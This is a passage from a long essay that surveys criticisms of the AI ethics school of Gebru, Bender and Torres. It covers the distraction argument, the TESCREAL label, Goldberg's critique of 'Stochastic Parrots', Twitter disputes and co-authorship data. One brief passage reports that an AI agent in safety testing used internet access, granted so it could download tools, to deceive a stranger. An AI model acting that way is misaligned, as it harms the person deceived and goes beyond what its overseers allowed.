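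Executives signed the best-known statement on extinction risk, but so did many academics, politicians and members of civil society. Executives were influential before anyone worried about AI, and those in the tobacco and energy industries usually played risks down.

The objection about how companies frame the debate is weaker. Swoboda and colleagues note that Google's chief executive called biased images from its Gemini model "unacceptable", and that whistleblowers accused OpenAI of using restrictive agreements to stop employees from telling regulators about safety risks. They take the OpenAI case as a sign that the company would rather have no discussion of harm. The school can easily accommodate this evidence, because a company may welcome vague talk of powerful future systems, which makes its product look impressive, and still dislike specific reports of faults in the product it sells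 today.

Politicians' actions are better evidence for the critics. Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, signed several bills on deepfakes and other present problems, and vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models. He was concerned that the vetoed bill could burden the state's AI companies, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that talk of catastrophe mainly serves those companies. Swoboda and colleagues also cite President Biden's executive order on AI, which covered bias, fraud and job losses. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, for reasons unrelated to fear of extinction.

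They also doubt the remaining premise, because attention isn't fixed and alarm about one danger of a technology may lead people to look harder at the others. They concede some trade-offs. For instance, someone worried about bias might want companies to clean their training data, while someone worried about extinction might think that a waste of effort. They conclude that the claims of distraction are "largely unsupported", which doesn't show that the claims are false.

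Gebru's argument is partly about motive. In June 2023 she questioned the credibility of people who had invested heavily in AI and praised its potential, then began to warn of its dangers. She has a point about executives who raise money to build a product while saying it might end the world. But a person can have a selfish reason for saying something true. The charge also doesn't fit Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate who left Google in 2023 so he could talk about the dangers of AI without considering how this affected the company.

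### Public concern, money and lawmakers' time

Hoes and Gilardi tested one form of the argument in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They preregistered their hypotheses and ran three experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five news headlines, with short introductions, about AI as an existential threat. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. All participants then rated various outcomes of AI.

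The existential headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but did not make them less worried about immediate harms overall. In the first experiment, people who had read about extinction also rated AI as slightly more capable of causing immediate harm, though this effect weakened in the third. People thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones, whatever they had read.

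In the second experiment, however, readers of the existential headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the large number of hypotheses, this result just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (an adjusted P value of 0.051, against 0.05). In the third experiment, which was larger, the difference was small, non-significant and in the opposite direction. The drop in the second experiment may well have been due to chance, but it is a reason to consider the paper's title slightly too confident.

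A bigger problem is that the ratings didn't require participants to prioritize. A participant could rate both extinction and biased hiring software ten out of ten, whereas a foundation with one grant to give or a parliament with limited time has to choose. Bender and Hanna are worried about regulators and resources, and showing a member of the public five headlines can't settle whether that worry is justified. It also can't show what years of such headlines might do.

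Funding is closer to the school's concern, and the figures for 2023, when existential risk first dominated the news, don't suggest a decline. The Ford Foundation gave DAIR $1 million over three years in 2021 and $1.1 million over two years in August 2023. Ford's support for the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, rose from $570,000 over five years to $1.33 million over three. That November, ten American philanthropies announced more than $200 million for work on AI's present harms. These figures don't show what the groups would have received if nobody had mentioned extinction, and grants can take a long time to follow a change in fashion.

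The record on lawmakers' time is more mixed. In 2023 members of the US Congress introduced bipartisan bills on deepfakes, privacy, workers' rights and interference in elections. But at the British government's AI Safety Summit that year, three of the four round tables about risks covered subjects related to existential risk, and only one covered democracy, civil rights and fairness. The organisers said that other national and international bodies were better placed to deal with present harms. In February 2025 the government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and announced that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. This is strong evidence for the school's view that one set of concerns can displace another. However, the new priorities included crime and national security, so extinction was not the only competing concern, and may not have been the main one.

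People who disagree about whether catastrophic risk is a distraction mostly disagree about the size of this risk. Proof that work on catastrophic risk takes resources from work on bias would not settle that question. If AI has a real chance of killing everyone, time spent on that danger is not a distraction, and if it has none, the time is wasted even if work on bias loses no funding.

### The argument from origins

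Gebru and Torres have a different explanation for why people talk about AI catastrophe. They gave their fullest account in a 2024 paper, which DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* introduces. It starts with the reasonable question of why so many companies want to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that could do almost any intellectual task, when nobody agrees on what it would be.

Their answer is the TESCREAL bundle, an acronym for seven movements. Transhumanists want to enhance human beings with technology. Extropians and cosmists want to go further and fill space with new kinds of minds, and singularitarians expect a superhuman intelligence fairly soon. Rationalists, a community that formed around the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, try to improve human reasoning. The other two movements are effective altruism and longtermism.

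Jaiswal (2025), in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, summarises the history behind the argument as two waves of eugenics. Eugenicists in the early twentieth century tried to improve the human stock by controlling who had children. Later eugenicists put their hopes in genetic engineering and other technologies, and Gebru and Torres place transhumanism in this second wave. The biologist Julian Huxley connects the two waves, since he popularised the word "transhumanism" in the 1950s and was president of the British Eugenics Society. Gebru and Torres argue that the later movements share people and ideas with transhumanism, and that old prejudices about race, class and disability survive in them. On this account, promises of utopia and warnings of extinction both make AGI seem so important that companies can avoid answering for what they are doing now.

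In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Ozy Brennan concedes that the label is useful for outsiders. Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research because he expects it to kill everyone, while the investor Marc Andreessen thinks that delaying it will cause deaths. Yet both assume that human minds are not unique, that the future will soon become very strange, and that intelligent life from Earth should spread across the stars. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, who would seem to a medieval peasant to belong to the same party because both believe in elections and free speech.

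Brennan, whose essay mostly criticizes Torres, objects that Torres treats people who share these premises as if they shared a whole ideology. An effective altruist may worry about AI without wanting to live forever or settle other galaxies. Torres also emphasizes thought experiments in which a tiny reduction in the risk of extinction outweighs many certain deaths. Brennan replies that moral philosophers of every kind discuss repugnant cases, and that the people who worry about AI are not gambling on tiny probabilities, because they generally expect dangerous systems well before 2100. So the dispute is mostly about facts. Whether someone puts AI ahead of climate change depends on whether they think it might drive humanity extinct within 30 years, not on what they believe about the far future.

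At least one prominent member of the school, Torres, takes catastrophe very seriously but rejects the longtermists' reasons for caring about it. In a passage that Brennan quotes, Torres writes that if technology keeps developing at its current rate, a global catastrophe is "almost certainly a matter of when rather than if". Torres also supports a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one. Brennan is less fair in discussing what would happen to premature babies if Torres ended all control of nature, though Brennan admits that Torres may not mean anything so sweeping.

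James Hughes and Eli Sennesh, who discussed the label on Bungacast's *Are we living in fast times* (2025), criticize it more harshly. Both defend a left-wing futurism and share some of the school's criticisms of Silicon Valley's elites. Their essay calls TESCREAL a conspiracy theory that connects scattered people and institutions into one toxic plot and ignores the progressive wing of each movement. They are right about the progressives, but calling the label a conspiracy theory goes too far. The movements overlap in ways anyone can notice without believing in a secret plan. Nick Bostrom, for example, co-founded the World Transhumanist Association and wrote much of the early work on existential risk.

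### Whether ancestry matters

An idea's origins don't make it false. Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics", also developed the statistical methods of correlation and regression, and researchers who measure racial bias in AI use them every day. The same kind of argument can be made against the critics. *Exploring the anti-TESCREAL ideology* traces Gebru and Torres's language about millenarian cults to theological disputes of the early and mid-twentieth century, but that does not make them wrong.

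The origin of a belief matters more when someone asks others to take it on trust. If people believe in AI catastrophe only because their social circle has always expected a machine god, their confidence is poor evidence that a catastrophe is coming. Gebru and Torres have given outsiders a reason to discount that circle's testimony, but not to discount an argument that anyone can check or AISI's record of what Mythos 5 did on GitHub.

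Their history is also more relevant to their original question of why people want to build AGI. Values do pass from one movement to the next, and a company that promises to benefit all humanity should expect people to ask whom it has in mind.

The 2024 paper also makes an argument that does not depend on history. As Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race* explains, Gebru and Torres hold that nobody can properly test the safety of a system meant to do any task. Engineers can test a bridge because they know what it is for and what loads it will carry. Gebru and Torres therefore want researchers to build systems with a well-defined purpose. Many AI safety researchers would recognise the problem. AISI's testers, for example, had allowed internet access so that agents could download tools, and did not anticipate that an agent would use it to deceive a stranger.

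## Objections from fellow ethics researchers and the charge of tribalism

A critic can share the school's worries about bias, labour and unaccountable companies and still think it makes its case badly. The school can't easily dismiss such critics as salesmen or longtermists, because they want many of the same things.

### Whether size was the right target

Yoav Goldberg, a computer scientist who works on language, wrote *A criticism of Stochastic Parrots* in January 2021, after reading the final version of the paper. He endorsed most of the paper and told others to read it, but he thought the question in its full title, whether language models can be too big, was the wrong one.

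Goldberg divided the concerns raised in the paper into the environmental cost of training, the unfathomable training data, and the models' tendency to repeat that data's flaws. He argued that none of these is really about model size. Google's Switch model has an enormous number of parameters but uses computing power efficiently, while a model that reuses the same parameters in several layers can have few parameters and still consume a lot of energy. A small model trained on bad text can be as racist as a large one and as hard to interpret. Goldberg feared that journalists and the public had already focused on size and would conclude that small models were safe.

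Gebru replied on social media that "size" included the size of the training data. Goldberg updated his essay the next day to say that this didn't justify the title. In his view, the paper shows that size is not enough, since a large dataset is not automatically diverse or good, but it doesn't show that size is bad.

Goldberg is right about bias and mostly right about energy, but less so about documentation, because the "documentation debt" that Bender and colleagues described gets worse as datasets grow. A commenter on his essay made a similar point about models. If a model with only 100 parameters could write as well as GPT-3, researchers could use brute force to work out how it did so. They can't do this for a model with billions of parameters, and the hardware needed even to run the largest models discourages many researchers from studying them.

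Another commenter, Roman Werpachowski, raised the opposite danger, that small datasets leave minorities out. Researchers who study fairness often use a German credit dataset with only 1,000 entries. It probably contains little information about the Sorbs, a Slavic minority of about 60,000 people. Choosing the data by hand doesn't solve this, since it may replace the internet's biases with the researcher's.

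### The data as it is or the world as it should be

Goldberg also objected that the paper was politically one-sided. He read the paper's section on risks as saying that a good language model reflects the world as its authors think it should be, a view he called North American and left-leaning. He agreed with many of the paper's opinions but objected that it acknowledged no alternative. One alternative is that a model should reflect how people actually use language, slurs included. A model that has never seen a slur can't recognise one, so it would be useless for detecting abuse. Historians and sociologists may want a model that keeps all the prejudices of the texts they study, and a model used to write fiction may have to make characters swear. Goldberg preferred to put any restrictions in the application built on the model, case by case.

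Several readers replied that Goldberg was attacking a position the paper doesn't take. The section on risks is full of conditional claims, such as that certain harms could follow if a model produces abusive language. Goldberg accepted that one could read it as advice to careful users. He said this reading had not seemed natural to him, but that anyone who held it probably agreed with most of his objection.

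The rest of "Stochastic Parrots" favours the milder reading. It objects to filtering out every page that contains a "bad word", which is hard to reconcile with wanting models never to encounter such words.

Goldberg was also accused of applying a double standard. Much research on language models assumes that bigger is better, and nobody asks its authors to declare this. Asking only dissenters to declare their assumptions makes them look less trustworthy. This is a fair complaint about how the field treats unpopular views, but it is a reason for everyone to declare their assumptions, and Goldberg could accept it without giving up his point.

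The longest reply came from a commenter using the name MadamePratolungo, who accused Goldberg of confusing the internet with the world. GPT-3 associated Muslims with terrorism, although the great majority of the world's two billion Muslims are not violent. Goldberg answered that he meant only that a model trained on Reddit should reflect Reddit. He conceded that models probably fail even at this, because they exaggerate what is common in their data and neglect what is rare.

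By then the two held similar views. Both thought that someone studying Reddit would want its prejudices left in, and that many other uses call for more care. Chatbot makers have since decided the matter themselves through post-training, and the result reflects neither the raw data nor any public agreement about how the world should be. Goldberg only briefly mentioned the question of who decides which words and attitudes a model should avoid, but it now looks like the most important part of his objection.

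### A metaphor that gets in the way

More recent critics object more to the effect of the phrase "stochastic parrots" on public debate than to the 2021 paper itself. In *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!*, Kempt and Lavie (2026) argue that the metaphor suited early language models but no longer suits "reasoning models", which write out intermediate steps, check them and use them to reach an answer. They agree with Bender that these systems lack grounding and don't understand as people do, but they object that "parrot" implies the systems are less capable, rather than just different in kind. They warn that people who take the word literally may underestimate the models, which makes them more vulnerable to the risks, and may see less need for regulation.

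This is plausible, but Kempt and Lavie offer no evidence that it has happened. Members of the school have themselves called for regulation. Bender, Gebru, McMillan-Major and Mitchell, who wrote the 2021 paper, demanded laws on disclosure and accountability in their reply to the pause letter. If the metaphor makes anyone complacent, it is more likely to be people who know nothing about the paper except the phrase.

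Lakel (2025), in *From LLM to LDM*, accepts for the sake of argument that language models don't understand as humans do, but calls this a tautology, since an artificial intelligence is not a human one. He objects that the parrot thesis stops there, with no category between mimicry and comprehension, and so doesn't help governments decide where these systems belong in public life. He would rather ask whose positions the models reproduce and whose they suppress, and have communities test them through public procedures.

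This is a reasonable criticism of the octopus argument, because Bender and Koller were not writing about governance. But it is unfair to the 2021 paper, "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", which examined whose views the training data contained and included young men on Reddit among them.

Eryk Salvaggio, a researcher who has often defended the paper, has a more practical problem with the parrot metaphor. In Cybernetic Forests' *On Flocks*, he explains why he is "stepping back" from it when he writes about AI agents. A diagram from an Anthropic executive showed a coding system made up of many copies of Claude, some of which regulate others. Salvaggio had extended the metaphor by calling such systems "stochastic flocks". But after defending "parrots" to a room of people who work on agents, he concluded that listeners often stop paying attention once they hear "stochastic parrots". Mitchell,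 who co-wrote the paper, had also published a piece headed "AI is not a stochastic parrot", though Salvaggio stresses that its argument goes beyond the headline and is not an attack on the paper.

He still thinks the 2021 paper is relevant. He argues that serious criticism never depended on AI being useless, so critics don't need to deny that it has improved. Someone who finds a coding agent helpful may still want to hear about its hidden labour or environmental impact, but will be less willing to listen to a critic who starts by insisting that the agent doesn't work.

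The metaphor also describes a model and leaves out the political economy around it, meaning who owns the system, who does the work and who bears the harms. Several of Salvaggio's worries about agents concern this political economy, including the loss of clear accountability and the growth of extraction and waste. When he raised questions that critics ask regardless of whether AI is useful, Bender asked who he was arguing with, since she and Hanna had covered "all of these concerns" in *The AI Con*. Salvaggio replied that his target was a writer who had dismissed AI's critics on the left, and that he hadn't yet read the book. Bender's answer is a good defence of the school's work as a whole, but a weaker defence of the metaphor, because few of the people who repeat the phrase will have read the book.

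### The charge of tribalism

Salvaggio's essay is also a complaint about how Bender treated him. When he wrote that the phrase made everyone "too weird", she replied that the hostility to this particular metaphor was "not unrelated to misogyny". He agreed, and she then asked him to examine the privilege that let him walk away from the abuse. A week later she posted that she could not get past the first sentence of his essay on flocks, "AI technology is advancing", and asked a series of questions. Salvaggio thought many of them were traps and that she had denied him the good faith one scholar owes another.

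This is his account of a quarrel he took part in, though he quotes Bender's posts at length. He admits that he may have misread neutral questions and that people often attack her in bad faith. Even so, she lost some goodwill from someone who was trying to defend her.

Others have made the charge more harshly, saying that members of the school insult their opponents, pressure them as a group and refuse to engage with their arguments. Much of the evidence comes from two quarrels on Twitter.

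The first dispute began in June 2020, before the Stochastic Parrots paper existed. A Duke University system for sharpening blurred photographs had turned a picture of Barack Obama into one of a white man. As Synced's *Yann LeCun Quits Twitter Amid Acrimonious Exchanges on AI Bias* (2020) recounts, LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, said that "ML systems are biased when data is biased" and that the same system trained on faces from Senegal would make everyone look African. Gebru replied that she was sick of this framing: "You can't just reduce harms caused by ML to dataset bias." She told him to listen and to learn from scholars such as Ruha Benjamin, who had spoken at a conference he helped to lead.

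LeCun said he had been talking about one particular model. In posts that The Gradient reproduced, he added that engineers used to introduce bias by designing a system's features by hand. Modern systems learn from raw data, he said, so data is now the main source of bias. Other researchers disagreed. David Ha of Google pointed out that as long as the field measures progress on biased data, its designs will absorb the bias too, and retraining will not simply remove it.

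After several days, LeCun wrote that he admired Gebru's work and was sorry that the way he had communicated "became the story". Gebru did not accept this as a real apology. She said the way he had communicated became the story because it was part of "a pattern of marginalization". LeCun left Twitter soon afterwards and asked people to stop attacking one another, and Gebru in particular.

LeCun's narrow claim about the Duke model was reasonable, and his critics might have granted it. Gebru's broader claim was also reasonable, and she had just given a tutorial on the subject. Telling someone to "just listen" is not an argument, but nothing she wrote in these exchanges was abusive, and LeCun chose to leave. Nicolas Le Roux, who later criticised Google's treatment of the Stochastic Parrots paper, told LeCun that he had seen many people get defensive in good faith until one day they stopped to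 listen. VentureBeat found it unsettling that a man of LeCun's privilege would argue technicalities while ignoring a Black colleague's work during worldwide protests over race.

The Duke researchers added a warning about racial bias to their paper. They also added a "model card", a standard format that Gebru had helped invent for summarizing how a system performs for different groups of people.

### Gebru and Domingos

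A second, much nastier quarrel began in December 2020, when Pedro Domingos, a retired computer scientist at the University of Washington, objected on Twitter to ethics reviews of papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. This led to a fight with Anima Anandkumar of Caltech, who published a list of people to block that included users who had liked his posts. She later deleted the list, apologised and closed her account. GeekWire reported that during the fight Domingos also accused Gebru, who had just lost her job, of "creating a toxic environment within Google AI" and denied that the company had fired her.

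Domingos's old department then publicly condemned him for belittling people and using the word "deranged", and a former doctoral student disavowed him. He accused the department of "cowering before the Twitter mob". Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, considered ethical review of AI research "absolutely essential" but told GeekWire it was hard to argue with Domingos's comments about online attacks and the refusal to allow a free exchange of ideas.

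Domingos did face group pressure, and the block list was a bad idea. But this is weak evidence against the school, because neither Anandkumar nor the heads of Domingos's department belonged to it. Domingos complained that activists had gone after him through his employer, but he had also said he was contacting Anandkumar's employer about her behaviour.

Gebru played a small part in the quarrel at first. According to *Men in tech are harassing Black female computer scientist after her Google ouster* (Goforth, 2021), she commented on Domingos's tweets three times on the first day. She linked to her team's account of her departure and told him that he didn't seem interested in facts. Domingos called this an insult. Later she did insult him, writing "go fuck yourself", and he replied, "This is how an AI ethicist speaks to a fellow computer scientist." He maintained that Gebru had started the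 dispute and that she and her supporters had defamed him.

In 2021 he also wrote *Beating Back Cancel Culture* for Quillette, presenting the affair as proof that people can fight cancel culture and win. His advice included goading opponents into overreaching and mocking them "mercilessly". Gebru thought he had been trying to catch her out, though she did not regret what she had said. A provoked insult is still an insult, but when an opponent is openly trying to provoke someone, her insults are poor evidence of how she treats critics in general.

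### Harassment, and complaints about tone

Gebru and her colleagues faced much worse. The Verge's *Timnit Gebru was fired from Google — then the harassers arrived* describes months of hostile tweets and emails. Michael Lissack, a former Wall Street whistleblower, had written a critique of the Stochastic Parrots paper, describing it as advocacy disguised as research. Goldberg cited that critique as partly similar to his own. Lissack also tweeted about 2,000 times in 17 days, mostly about the controversy over Gebru. He reported Bender to her university for "research misconduct" and wrote to Hanna that she was "next". When a doctoral student tweeted parts of Domingos's article, Lissack posted a statement she had made about her mental illness and suggested that she get help. He later called that post an error.

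Anonymous accounts called Gebru a bitch and told her to "go back to Africa". Two of the accounts claimed to belong to Google employees, which Google denied. Domingos shared screenshots that one of them had posted, and when Bender reported the account for harassment, he suggested that she was prejudiced. He denied creating any fake accounts. Twitter suspended Lissack for just over a week in February 2021. In March, Jeff Dean of Google said publicly that he had asked Lissack to stop contacting people who did not want to hear from him.

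Shortly after she lost her job at Google, Gebru told MIT Technology Review that people in her position get a reputation as troublemakers for being "too loud". She compared working there to screaming while somebody shoots at you, as everyone else tries to stop the screaming. She told The Verge that men like Domingos "hide behind civility and enable the trolls".

The objection is serious because people with power can more easily stay calm, so a rule that only calm people deserve a hearing will exclude many of those with the most to complain about. Domingos's posts were generally more polite than the anonymous ones, but he still helped to circulate some of the abuse. Tone is also weak evidence of who is right, and neither Gebru's anger nor LeCun's apology settles their dispute over bias.

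But this defense only addresses complaints about tone. In an intellectual dispute, failing to respond to an argument matters more than responding angrily, and here the record is mixed. Before the dispute with Google, Gebru and her co-authors sought comments on their draft from people who build large language models and from people likely to disagree with them. She also debated Goldberg, who revised his essay as a result. However, the TESCREAL label makes it easy to treat a critic as a representative of a bundle of movements, and it encourages readers to consider an opponent's affiliations before the opponent's argument.

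### Whether the hostility ran one way

In 2023, after hundreds of researchers and executives signed a statement on the risk of extinction from AI, a writer on a forum for effective altruists complained that hostility between the safety and ethics camps was growing and came mainly from the ethics side. The writer acknowledged that this was an impression and they might have been looking out for such hostility. They wanted the safety camp to push back publicly against Torres, and wondered about legal action over accusations of eugenics.

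Others on such forums agreed that AI safety researchers were mostly neutral or friendly towards AI ethics. But one added that AI ethics researchers also faced harsh criticism from mainstream machine-learning researchers, popular writers close to the safety movement, and vicious anonymous accounts. Someone attacked by all of these may not work out which camp each critic belongs to. Another said that online, safety people often gave the impression that fairness research was close to useless. People who feel such contempt may not consider it hostile because it is less overt than an insult, but the researchers it targets probably will.

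One safety enthusiast wrote warm emails to Gebru and Bender and urged others to do the same, but a reader warned that the emails might come across as condescending. Other readers thought that the school would never engage in good faith and was best ignored, a belief that will go untested if enough people on both sides hold it about each other.

### Who writes papers with whom

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured how separate the safety and ethics camps are. They used keyword lists and then a language model to pick out 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from more than 100,000 at 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. Of these, 2,874 were on safety, 2,959 on ethics, and 609 on both. They then mapped who had written papers with whom.

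Roytburg and Miller found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within either the safety camp or the ethics camp. They also report that 5% of papers account for more than 85% of the connections between the camps, so the departure of a few well-connected people could cut many of the links. After five steps from one co-author to the next, only 16.9% of pairs with one safety and one ethics researcher were connected, compared with 21.5% when they shuffled the labels at random.

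Most of the concentration of links reflects how co-authorship works in this field, where a few prolific people connect almost everyone. The best-connected 5% of authors lay on 88.1% of the shortest paths between the camps, but the figure was still 86.4% when the labels were shuffled. The headline figure also understates how much the camps overlap, since 51% of authors with at least two papers in the collection had used keywords from both lists.

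The separation is real, but it isn't evidence of hostility, because safety and ethics researchers often have different training, use different methods and attend different conferences, which would keep them apart even if they were on good terms. Roytburg and Miller note that they measured collaboration and not influence, so a researcher who regularly reads and cites the other camp but never writes with it looks isolated in their data.

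Their figures also don't show who is to blame. The absence of a joint paper doesn't show which of two researchers was unwilling to collaborate, or whether either had considered it. By their count, 73.5% of safety researchers' collaborations stayed within their own side, compared with 68.2% for ethics researchers, which gives no support to the idea that only the ethics camp keeps its distance. The school is also a handful of people among thousands of authors, so the study could have produced the same results even if Gebru and LeCun had never interacted.
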